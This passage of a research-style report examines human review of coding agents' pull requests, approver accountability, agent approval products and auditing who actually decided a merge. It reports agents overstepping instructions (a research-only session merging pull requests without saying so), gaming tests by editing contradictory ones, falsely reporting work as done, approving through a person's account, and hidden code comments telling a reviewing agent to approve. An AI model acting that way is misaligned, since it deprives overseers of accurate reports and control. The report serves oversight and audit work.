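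One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water, but the operators believed it had closed because a light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received power to open, not its actual position. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at this kind of flying.

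The payments database lead could face similar problems. If GitHub counts a skipped trial as a passed check, she may believe the trial took place. If agents write nearly every migration for two years, she may also forget what a failed index build leaves behind and become less able to judge the evidence.

Defenders of the role can reply that it is fair to hold someone responsible if they have real power to refuse a change and enough time to review it. Suppose the lead approves the index migration, the index build fills the live server's disk, and payments stop. On this view, she is responsible for the outage if she had that power and time, and less responsible if she lacked either.

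| What happened before she accepted | Power to refuse | Time to look | Who should answer for the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report showed too little free space, and she didn't open it | Yes | Yes | The lead |
| Her manager told her the release would go ahead whatever she decided | No | Yes | The manager |
| She had sixty other changes to decide on that day | Yes | No | Mainly whoever set her workload |
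| A faulty script reported the free space on the wrong server | Yes | Yes | Whoever maintains the script |

The reply works for the first three cases but not the fourth, where she had power and time but couldn't have found the fault without redoing someone else's work. Holding someone responsible is therefore fair only if they also had evidence from which a competent person could detect the problem. The third case is less clear. She could have let the request lapse, which would have counted as a refusal, so she bears some responsibility for accepting a change she hadn't read. But if her manager criticises her for every lapse, she hardly has that option.

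The approver's power to refuse can be weak in practice. A refusal annoys the requester immediately, whereas a careless approval usually has no consequences because most changes work. A company that wants approvers to use this power has to protect those who refuse, even when the change later turns out to have been safe.

These conditions also limit what a company can copy from open-source policies. A kernel contributor can fairly take "full responsibility" for a patch because they choose whether to submit it and how long to spend on it. The payments lead doesn't choose how many migrations her colleagues request from agents. If her employer made her fully responsible for all of them without controlling the number, she would be in the position Elish describes.

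Removing the lead's name wouldn't solve the problem, because if "the team" approves a change, each member can assume that somebody else has read it, and the company can still blame whoever clicked the button after an outage. It is fairer to hold people responsible for what they control: the database engineer for the trial, the platform team for the checks, the manager for the workload, and the lead for her judgement of the evidence. The record of her decision should include the evidence she had at the time, and she should be able to give up the role if her manager won't give her time for it.

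## How much people can review, and whether agents should approve instead

The payments lead can study a migration properly only if she doesn't get too many each day. Agents have made changes easier to propose, but judging one takes about as long as before. So a team that insists on human approval can end up with a long queue, or with people approving changes without thinking about them. Some companies now offer agents that approve routine changes themselves.

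### How often people review agents' changes

Most of the research covers public repositories, where anyone can read the history of a pull request. Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, examined 25,264 pull requests that Copilot, Codex and Claude Code produced between May and July 2025 in 2,361 public repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. The paper reports that in 78.9% of the pull requests, one developer both reviewed the agent's work and added commits to it, though its count of 19,488 works out to 77%. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the work without changing it. Only 11.3% involved two or more people.

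Projects merged requests with a single reviewer about as often as those that involved several people (81.2% versus 80.3%), Raida told Help Net Security for *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*. But the work differed, with single reviewers mostly handling new features and groups mostly handling fixes.

These figures suggest that nearly every change had a human reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found far less human involvement in the larger collection that Raida and Hou had drawn on. Of 33,596 agent pull requests, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only from other agents, and 15.9% showed some human involvement. The gap is probably because Raida and Hou included whoever merged or closed the request, while Duma and colleagues looked for review comments. Someone who merged a change without commenting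 would therefore appear only in Raida and Hou's count, whether or not they had read the change.

Pull requests from people get light review too. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found visible human involvement in 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the people's. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2% of those on people's requests.

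The person who reviews an agent's change is often the person who asked for it. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the pull request's author was the only human reviewer for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% of people's. The author of an agent's pull request here usually means the person who set the agent to work. Only 4.6% of agents' pull requests had a single reviewer who was not the author, compared with 18.7% of people's. At the payments company, the equivalent would be the engineer who wanted the index also approving it.

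Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) covers a newer public sample of 230 agent pull requests merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026. Of these, 44.3% had no review from a human other than the author. The share ranged from about an eighth for Cursor to two thirds for Claude Code, but 230 requests across six agents are too few to rank the agents reliably.

Heavy AI users seem to account for much of the missing review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of their pull requests without traceable AI use, and the rate for those with AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the difference, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in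 early 2024, before they had such agents, to below 30%. Their work was already reviewed less often than their colleagues' before the change.

### What happens after an approval

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, compared what happened to agents' and people's pull requests in five public repositories between January and June 2025. The sample has 1,059 requests from agents, nearly all from one agent, Devin, and 953 from people.

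| Step | Agents' requests | People's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| Someone else approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

Once somebody had approved a change, its chance of being merged hardly depended on who had written it. Much of the overall gap in merge rates comes from people who merged their own work without approval. In the repository of Airbyte, a data-transfer tool, authors merged 136 of the 145 human-written requests that no one else had approved. Devin's requests had to wait for somebody else, so these projects were already applying something close to the payments agent's policy to Devin, but not to people.

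The 89% in the first row overstates how much attention people gave. In the repository of crewAI, a toolkit for building agents, a maintainer's account had posted an AI-written review on 220 of the 283 agent requests, and on 162 of those, nobody else had commented.

A good change can also go unmerged for lack of attention. Devin proposed deleting two lines in crewAI that, by its account, sent the same text to a language model twice. The request got the AI-written comment but no approval, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the request within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

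### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses review records from a mid-sized software company, which private companies rarely share with researchers. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

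| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

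The company kept up by sending fewer changes through careful review. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of its merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, but that figure later fell. For pull requests that got a written human comment, it peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase.

None of this visibly harmed the code. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change also fell slightly. Authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This could mean that the lost human reviews had not been catching many problems.

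He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly. Their measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain, and the company may have applied its AI label more often to safe changes. Reversals are an especially poor measure for a change like the payments index. If the agent omits `CONCURRENTLY`, payments stop while the index builds, but the finished index works, so nobody has reason to reverse the change. The company was also enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see smaller gains.

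### How a review queue grows

Reviewers don't have to be overloaded for waits to become long. Suppose the payments lead can finish 10 reviews a day at an average of 15 minutes each, spread evenly over the day, and nobody else can do them. Requests arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and she takes them in order. Review times vary widely (the model assumes an exponential distribution), and nobody withdraws a request. If $\lambda$ requests arrive per day and she can finish $\mu$, the long-run average time from request to decision, in days, is

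$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

| Requests per day | Share of her capacity | Average number waiting or under review | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 2 days |
| 10 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 8 requests a day to 9.5 adds less than a fifth to her work, but it makes the average wait four times as long and raises the share of requests that take more than two days from 2% to 37%. Many of those requests would pass the payments team's deadline and lapse before she reached them. If her load doubled, as each reviewer's did at He and colleagues' company, she would get 16 requests a day and the queue would grow by six every day.

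At 9.5 requests a day, the reviewer could bring the wait back down to half a day by spending 13 minutes on each review instead of 15, and probably nobody would notice. At 16 requests a day, she would have to cut each review to just over eight minutes to achieve the same wait.

Real waits are longer than in this model when an agent works through a list of tasks overnight and delivers its requests in a burst, and shorter when reviews take similar amounts of time. The gate can also shorten the wait. If 1.5 of the 9.5 daily requests lack evidence and the agent will have to repeat them anyway, refusing them automatically cuts the average wait from two days to half a day.

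### Approval by habit

A reviewer who is short of time can also start approving changes without reading them. If 98 of every 100 migrations that reach the lead are sound, approving all of them unread gives the right result 98 times and saves her a lot of work. She learns about the other two only if something breaks and somebody traces it to her approval. An engineer can develop the same habit faster from permission prompts on their own machine, because an agent may ask many times an hour and nearly every request is harmless.

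The rise in silent approvals at the company He and colleagues studied fits this account but doesn't prove it, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add. Other figures from the same company are evidence against it. AI-labelled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than similar-sized changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code. Reviewers who engage with an agent's change therefore seem to work at least as hard on it as on other changes, but fewer changes get that treatment.

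ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports that half of developers say they don't check AI-generated code because it takes longer than reviewing a colleague's. Self-reports are weak evidence of people's habits, though.

A better test is to look for faults in changes that projects have already accepted. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged changes in which an agent had tried to make a program faster or less wasteful. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. In ten of those, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs it was supposed to handle. One change was to a rate limiter, which stops any one client from sending too many requests. After the change,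 it let blocked clients back in once more than 1,024 were active.

The projects' own tests gave little warning. The tests in the pull request could run on the old code in 28 cases, and in 17 of those they passed, so passing them was not evidence that the change had achieved anything.

Qi and colleagues chose changes that were easy to rerun, so their sample favoured small changes whose gains vanish easily. They had no human-written changes to compare these with, and a merge doesn't show that anybody read the code. The results show that faulty changes get accepted, but not how many faults an attentive reviewer would miss.

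### The case for approval by agents

If reviewers fall behind and approve many changes without comment, their approval may delay changes without making them safer. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. He lists three purposes of review: finding defects, enforcing standards, and spreading knowledge of the code through the team. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and he argues that agents can serve all three purposes more cheaply. They can read the whole file, its history and its tests at any hour, fix the problems they find, and write an explanation for colleagues.

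Monperrus considers it a dead end to have agents write code that people must review. He argues that subtle errors in plausible code are hard to catch by reading, so reviewers approve the code because it looks right and the tests pass. As agents write faster, the review queue grows and each review becomes more hurried. Data from He et al. support his claim about review capacity more clearly than his claim about careless approval.

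His evidence that agents are good enough is weaker. The paper reports no new experiment and relies heavily on agents' success at SWE-bench. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass that benchmark's tests. SWE-bench also tests fixing known bugs, which is a different skill from noticing unknown ones in somebody else's change.

Monperrus would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must answer for the result. A migration on a table of 200 million payments would probably still go to the lead, but help pages, small fixes and routine updates to outside libraries would not.

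Two large vendors now sell approval by agents. GitHub has offered it in preview through Copilot since September 2026. *Who Approved This?* reports that, as of October, Anthropic's review agents commented on nearly every pull request inside the company but didn't approve any. In November, Anthropic launched a beta of Claude Ship, which approves pull requests.

Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes three parts of Claude Ship. Code Review looks for problems in a pull request. PR Steward fixes failing tests and responds to reviewers' comments, but can't approve or merge. Claude Approvals applies a policy that the team writes in plain language and keeps in a repository file. The Tech Portal points out that if the team has also turned on GitHub's automatic merging, a change can go from pull request to merged code without human involvement.

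The policy can treat different changes differently. Anthropic itself sorts changes by risk, according to Spargo (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*. Updates to written instructions may need no human approval once the automatic checks pass, ordinary product changes may need one reviewer, and the riskiest may need two. For the payments repository, a policy might read:

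> Claude may approve changes to help pages once the required checks have passed. The payments database lead or her deputy must approve every migration. A member of the platform team must approve any change to this policy.

The last sentence needs a branch rule behind it, because the file is now part of the gate.

Anthropic reports that its Claude Code team merged more than twice as many pull requests in September as in June, while the share that the team later reversed fell by more than 40%. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures, and they don't measure what Claude's approvals contributed, because Claude's review was only one layer of the team's process. The number of reversals may also have risen even though the share fell. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reversed 20% more changes than before.

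The company warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities, and recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode, in which the agent reports what it would have decided but approves nothing. This is sensible, but a team should be careful about what it concludes from the trial. Suppose the agent would have approved 300 changes and people refused none of them. The agent's true rate of wrong approvals could still be about 1%, even if the people were right every time. If they were approving by habit, their agreement is little evidence that the agent was right. During the trial, somebody should study a sample of those changes carefully and run the code where possible.

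### Shared blind spots, accountability and outside knowledge

Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake in 4 of every 100 migrations, and a reviewing agent misses a quarter of such mistakes. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the causes of the mistakes, one of the four bad migrations gets through. But the two agents may fail for the same reason. If an agent omits `CONCURRENTLY` because it never considered the size of the table, a reviewer built on the same model may not consider it either. In the worst case, all four bad migrations get through, and the reviewer's approval makes them look safer.

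Monperrus acknowledges this risk for models from the same family. He suggests requiring several agents based on different models to agree, and training reviewers to say when they are unsure. Different models should help, but the same small test database could still mislead all of them. He also concedes that nobody has a complete defence against instructions hidden in the code under review, such as a comment telling the reviewing agent to approve. A human reviewer would probably find such a comment suspicious.

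Evidence on how well agents review is mixed and mostly indirect. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) analyses 3,109 pull requests and finds that projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by agents, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. In a sample of 98 agent-reviewed requests that projects had closed without merging, about three fifths had received feedback that was at most 30% useful. Poor reviewing may not explain the lower merge rate, since maintainers could be leaving agents to review the requests they care least about. But noisy feedback still takes up people's time, because someone has to read through it to find the comments that matter.

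Accountability is a separate problem, because an agent can't answer for a decision. Monperrus would send uncertain and high-risk changes to a person, which leaves no one responsible for the routine ones. A team could make whoever writes the approval policy responsible for every change the policy allows. That is reasonable for help pages, but it is a much broader commitment than the lead makes with a grant. She accepts one revision after seeing the evidence, while the policy writer accepts a whole class of changes before any of them exists. One badly worded sentence in the policy can let in hundreds of changes.

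People can also check a change against things that aren't in the repository. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which most human interventions on agents' pull requests were guidance, including explanations of a project's conventions and circumstances. It also cites a finding that AI tools' review comments lead to changes less often than people's do. A team can write down its conventions for an agent to check, but it won't write down everything. The payments lead may know that the table moves to another server on Thursday, or that a large customer starts sending payments that night. Even a very capable agent can't learn either fact from the code alone.

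The full-size trial also supplies new information, and agents can run some tests of that kind. Qi and colleagues used an agent based on Claude Opus in their reruns of accepted changes. For the payments team, a reviewing agent could point out a missing `CONCURRENTLY` or an incomplete log before the request reaches the lead, leaving her more of her 15 minutes for what the agent can't know, such as the move on Thursday.

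## Checking afterwards that a person decided

Six months after the index goes live, an auditor might ask who accepted it. GitHub shows an approval of commit `7be03d1` from the payments lead's account at five past two. If the lead sometimes lets an agent use her account, the auditor can't tell from this whether she made the decision herself.

Chung and Hassan ran into the same problem in public repositories in *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026). They reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests involving five coding agents, more than 90% of them from April to September 2025. They treated the account that merged a pull request as its approver, and classed the account as an agent if GitHub listed it as a bot or its name contained a word such as "bot" or "claude". By this definition, agents approved 54 pull requests, or 0.24% of those merged. People had already reviewed 33 of the 54,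 and a bot only carried out the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review, and the histories don't show whether their teams had set them to merge automatically once the tests passed or a program had made the decision alone.

Chung and Hassan therefore distinguish between who executed a merge and who decided on it. They treat the 21 merges, 0.07% of the sample, as an upper limit on the merges that agents decided alone. That limit holds only if agents use their own accounts, because the method counts any merge made through a person's account as that person's.

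### The account, the program and the decider

An approval reaches GitHub from an account, through a program such as a web browser or an agent session. The decider is the person or agent who decided that the change was acceptable. Here are three ways the approval of the index could have come about.

| What happened | Account | Program | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead studied the trial result and clicked the button | The lead's | Her browser | The lead |
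| She studied the trial result and told her agent to approve | The lead's | An agent session | The lead |
| Her agent reviewed the change and approved it while she was in a meeting | The lead's | An agent session | The agent |

GitHub could store the same review record in all three cases. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, the record contains the account, the review's text, a state such as "approved", the time, the commit, and the account's relationship to the repository. It has no field for which program was used or who made the decision. GitHub checks the login or access token sent with a request, and either works no matter who made the decision.

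A company's audit log can add some evidence about the program. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains that, for actions outside GitHub's website, the log includes a fingerprint of the access token and the type of authentication. If the lead's agent has its own token, an auditor can distinguish its approvals from the ones she gave in her browser.

The log records more detail for Copilot. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes entries that mark the actor as an agent, identify its session where there was one, and name the person who initiated the event. Only enterprise owners can use the view that shows these entries, and it covers the last 180 days. The entries still don't identify who approved the agent's work, since an engineer who starts a session may never look at its output.

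### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

*Who Approved This?* examines the problem at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for investment funds. Its author, Adam Manji, is the company's technical lead. Prospective clients asked how the company protects those documents, so it began preparing for a SOC 2 audit. It chose to rely on a rule requiring every change to the main branch and every release to be approved by someone other than its author.

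The engineering team consists of Manji and two software engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Most worked on changes, but one coordinated the others and ran the merges, and another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. No agent had its own GitHub account. Manji's sessions used the technical lead's account, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and edit the branch protection.

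The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged into its product repository between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji associates 657 (84%) with agents. Of these, 229 had an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. The other 428 had no marker but came from Manji's account, where agents opened nearly all pull requests. Manji could check 342 of the 428 against saved transcripts, which confirmed that agents had opened 330.

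Manji drew on four sources:

- GitHub's records of pull requests, reviews, commits and test runs
- transcripts of the agent sessions on Manji's own machine, about 2,240 files
- the team's written briefs, hand-offs and decisions
- the branch-protection settings as they stood on 16 October

These sources have gaps. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the earliest surviving ones date from 14 September. The company's GitHub plan didn't include API access to the audit log, so Manji had to reconstruct earlier protection settings from the team's change log and the transcripts.

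To find out which actions came from agents, Manji searched the transcripts for approval and merge commands and matched each one to the GitHub event that followed. A hand check of 30 matches found one error, a merge matched to the wrong agent command.

The history falls into three periods. During set-up, until 27 September, administrators could merge without an approval, and most merges happened that way. During the transition, from 28 September to 2 October, the team worked under the approval rule but made exceptions. From 3 October, the rule stayed in force.

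### Recomputing the test for each merge

Manji didn't assume that GitHub had enforced the rule. For each merge, a script checked the records for an approval from someone other than the author and a passed run of the required check. Both had to come before the merge and apply to the exact revision merged. For a merge of head revision $h$ at time $m$, the test is

$$
\begin{aligned}
& \big(\exists a:\ a.account \neq author \,\wedge\, a.version = h \,\wedge\, a.time < m\big) \\
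& \wedge\ \big(r.result = pass \,\wedge\, r.end < m\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $a$ is an approval that was still valid at the merge, meaning that GitHub hadn't dismissed it and the reviewer hadn't replaced it with a later review. The symbol $r$ stands for the latest run of the required check on $h$ that started before the merge. Without such a run, the merge fails the test.

In the payments example, the normal tests passed on `7be03d1` at 11:05, the lead approved it at 14:05, and the merge followed at 14:20, so the merge passes the check. It would have failed if she had approved at 14:25, even if she had read everything carefully. A merge of `c92fa14` would also have failed, because she approved a different commit.

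The script has to retrieve every run of the check. By default, GitHub returns only the latest one, so a rerun after the merge could hide an earlier failure. Unlike GitHub, the script doesn't accept a skipped check as a pass. For 786 pull requests it needs roughly a thousand read-only queries, few enough for a team to run it on a schedule.

The results below exclude 63 pull requests from a bot that updates outside software libraries.

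| Period | Merges | Valid approval of the merged revision | Required check passed first | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 (98%) |
| Enforced, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 (100%) |

During set-up, nearly all the exceptions lacked the required approval. In 264 merges, nobody but the author had approved the change beforehand, and in another 22 the approval was for an earlier revision. During the transition, reviewers approved 14 of the 18 exceptions after the merge and never approved the other 4. Across the study, exceptions occurred where enforcement was suspended, was misread or did not apply.

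The perfect score on the main branch is expected, because GitHub blocks a merge that lacks either item while protection is on. It confirms that the setting worked for those two weeks. The recomputation is more useful for finding merges that the setting didn't cover, such as the six failures in the enforced period, all of which were merges into unprotected working branches. Reporting only the overall 98% would have hidden both the perfect score on the main branch and where the failures occurred.

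A payments team would need to add two conditions. The formula accepts an approval from anyone except the author, even the web designer's approval of a migration, so the team should require that the approval came from the database lead or her deputy. It should also require a record of the full-size trial on the merged revision, because the required check covers only the normal tests.

### Why 71 approvals are not 71 missing decisions

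For 71 of the 263 merges into main (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent session had submitted it. In 57 of these, the change also carried a marker from an engineer's agent. One agent had worked on the change and another had submitted the approval, but GitHub showed one person approving another person's work.

Manji made some of the decisions on those 71 changes, and the session only passed them on. Manji left others to sessions with instructions to review critically. Both kinds of decision leave the same approval on GitHub, and Manji kept no record of which was which, so nobody can now work out, even roughly, how many of the 71 changes a person decided on. The transcripts show that a session reviewed a change and submitted the approval, but not whether Manji had read the change.

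Engineers' accounts approved the other 192 merges, but that doesn't prove that people decided them. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, and one of the engineers also uses review agents. The number of approvals that agents decided on their own could therefore be higher or lower than 71.

GitHub's record of who merged a change has the same weakness. Excluding the library bot's merges, Manji's account carried out 317 of the 332 merges in the study from 28 September, and agent sessions ran or scheduled at least 286 of them.

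By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production, so the SOC 2 auditor could select any of those 43 for testing. Manji expects the auditor to assume that the technical lead personally gave the approvals, and plans to explain the arrangement in the description of the company's system. That is better than leaving the assumption uncorrected, but it won't make up for the missing decisions.

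### What the two engineers say they review

Manji asked both engineers five questions on 18 October. They answered separately and rated three statements on a five-point scale.

| Statement | First engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| I read and understand every changed line of an agent-built pull request | 3 | 4 |
| Reviewing one takes the same effort as reviewing a colleague's work | 3 | 4 |
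| I know when an agent prepared a pull request from someone else's account | 2 | 3 |

The first engineer has agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks their findings against real data or output, reads the exact text that will go out, and decides whether to approve. This is a human decision, but it is narrower than an auditor might assume, because the engineer mainly checks what the agents found and could miss a fault they overlooked. A team can avoid this misunderstanding by writing down what an approval means. For example, the payments lead's approval could mean that she has read the migration and the trial result herself, regardless of what her agents told her.

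Both engineers found review most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code. The first engineer ran a test from one agent-built change five times on a local machine, and it failed three times, although the automated run had passed. The change was fixed before the merge. Approving a change again after an update that didn't alter it took almost no effort and added little. With only two respondents, both managed by Manji, the answers are best read as illustrations.

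### Conditions and corrections that existed only as text

On 16 October, the first engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that the software would otherwise accept as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were on the main branch before anyone had made the fix. The engineer later submitted the fix for one of them as a separate pull request.

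A branch rule checks a review's status but not its text. If the payments lead approves the index "provided the live server has 20 gigabytes free", the condition doesn't block the merge. She should request changes instead, and approve once someone has shown her the free space. An auditor could search past approvals for words such as "provided", "once" and "after", then check whether each condition was met before the merge.

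The team's corrections to its agents had a similar weakness. Between 21 September and 8 October, the team recorded 45 standing corrections for later sessions to read. Manji found that a technical control fully enforced 3 of them and partly enforced 7. The other 35 existed only as text, so they worked only if a session received the file and followed it. An AI model helped sort the corrections, and no second person classified them independently, so the exact split is uncertain.

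The team already had reason to be wary of relying on written instructions. In August, a session told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The session's report didn't mention these actions, so the team found out through a routine query. An auditor can use a written instruction as evidence of what the team wanted, but needs records of what the agents did to show that they obeyed it.

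### An audit procedure

*Who Approved This?* ends with an eight-item checklist. Here it is rearranged as steps for an auditor, or for a team checking itself.

| Step | What to look for | Status at Bashi AI |
|---|---|---|
| List the branches that the rule covers | A stated reason for each branch left out | Proposed |
| Check who can approve and who can edit the protection rules | Agents have their own accounts, their approvals don't count, and only people can edit the rules | Proposed |
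| Check who approved the latest push | Someone other than the account that pushed it | Proposed |
| Check how the merge tool reads test results | It reads the named check on the head revision, not an overall status | In place during the study |
| Recompute the merge test for every merge | Results for each branch, with a reason for every failure | Run once, for the study |
| Compare the failures with a log of protection changes | Who or what made each change and why, and what the required check contained at the time | Proposed |
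| Trace each approval and merge to a session | A session identifier in the review or merge message | Proposed |
| Ask reviewers what they read and what they rely on | Answers that match what the team says an approval means | Proposed as a routine; asked once, for the study |

Only one item was fully in place. Three days after the study ended, agents were still using Manji's account. Manji planned to act on four of the proposals before the audit: introducing separate accounts, the rule on the latest push and session identifiers, and deciding which branches to cover.

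The evidence behind the procedure comes from one startup with three engineers, and the rule was fully in force for only two weeks of the study. Manji also directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and wrote the paper with help from Claude. No auditor has assessed the company's evidence or the checklist. The study shows that records can appear to show a two-person control even when nobody can say who decided, but it can't show how often this happens elsewhere. Most of the proposed steps follow from how GitHub works, so they are reasonable to adopt, though nobody has measured how much they would help.

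Separate accounts are probably the most valuable step, but they aren't enough alone. On GitHub, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. Manji suggests a `CODEOWNERS` file that lists only people, together with the setting that requires an owner's approval. An agent could then still comment and even approve, but its approval wouldn't satisfy the rule. The payments team's file covers only migrations and the gate's own files, so an agent's approval could still count for everything else. The team can fix this by adding a general line at the top:

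```
*  @acme/engineers
```

The line has to come first because GitHub uses the last matching line, and the `engineers` team must contain no agent accounts. If the company wants agents to approve some changes, the agents should use their own names, so that an auditor can at least count their approvals and compare them with the policy. GitHub allows this with Copilot, and a later commit cancels Copilot's approval just as it would a person's.

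A session identifier that an agent writes into a review, or a note such as "approved on the lead's instructions", is only the agent's claim. A record of a person's decision is independent evidence only if it arrives through a channel that the agent can't use. The payments lead's grant would qualify if she issued it from an account whose login and tokens no agent holds.

Reviewers may find such records useful too. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said that before approving AI-written pull requests they valued clear statements of ownership and information about where the code came from. The survey collected opinions and didn't observe how people review.

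The team also has to keep the records long enough for an audit. A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a period of months, but Claude Code's transcripts last about 30 days and GitHub shows only the last 180 days of Copilot's activity. Both records could be gone by the time the auditor asks about the index. Soon after each merge, the team should copy the relevant entries and the branch-protection settings in force that day to storage that its agents can't edit.

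With these records, the auditor could establish that the lead's own account approved `7be03d1`, that no agent could use that account, and that the trial result was available to her before she approved. The records wouldn't prove that she read the result. Chung and Hassan point out that a thirty-second approval and a thorough review look the same in the event records they used. The auditor could pick a few recent migrations and ask her what the trials showed and why she accepted the remaining risks. She may not remember every figure, but if she can't explain any of the decisions, the approvals are weak evidence that she made them.

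## How often agents report unfinished work as done

When the payments agent had no trial result, it reported that it couldn't show the migration was safe, and it stopped. If it had instead reported "index added, all tests pass", the gate would still have blocked the merge, but the team wouldn't have learned from the report what was missing. Researchers have measured how often agents claim more than they have achieved, in real coding sessions and on benchmarks. The figures range from a few percent to more than three quarters, mostly because the studies count different things.

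### Four outcomes

A finished run can end in four ways, depending on what the agent did and what it reported.

| Outcome | What the agent reports about the index | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| True completion | "The index meets all five criteria" | Every criterion has a passing result on the head revision |
| False completion | "The index is done and everything works" | The migration omits `CONCURRENTLY`, so payments stop during the build |
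| Disclosed shortcut | "The index is done, but I left out `CONCURRENTLY`, so payments will stop during the build" | The same migration, with the same effect |
| Honest block | "I can't show that payments continue, because nobody has run the trial" | There is no trial result |

An agent that takes a shortcut and discloses it can leave the same code and test results as one that takes the shortcut and falsely reports the work as done. A program that labels runs only by the agent's actions can't distinguish the two, and will count some honest reports as lies. Labels based only on the report are also unreliable, because true and false claims of completion can use the same words.

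In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) describes a pilot in which Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, had to fix one faulty function in a small Python project. Ghosh made each task impossible by adding a test that contradicted another test on the same input. At the end of each run, the model submitted "done" or "not done" with a short report. In nine of the first 12 runs, it edited the contradictory test and submitted "done". A label based only on the model's actions counted all nine submissions as false, even though every report had mentioned the edit.

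Some of these disclosures were poor. One report read "fixed a typo in the regression test", which discloses the edit but makes it sound harmless. A disclosed shortcut still fails the criterion, so the payments gate should block it just as it blocks a false completion. Disclosure helps because the decision owner learns about the problem without having to find it.

### What developers complain about

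*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 coding sessions that developers had made public, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. An AI model searched the sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and found 16,118. Two researchers checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a deployment had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it hadn't.

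Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of problems that involved misreporting rose, but problems of all kinds became less frequent per developer message, so the rise doesn't show that misreporting became more common. The rise also wasn't statistically significant when Tang and colleagues looked separately at agents in code editors and agents on the command line. Some of it may reflect the growing use of command-line agents, for which misreporting made up 26.66% of the episodes, compared with 20.36% in editors.

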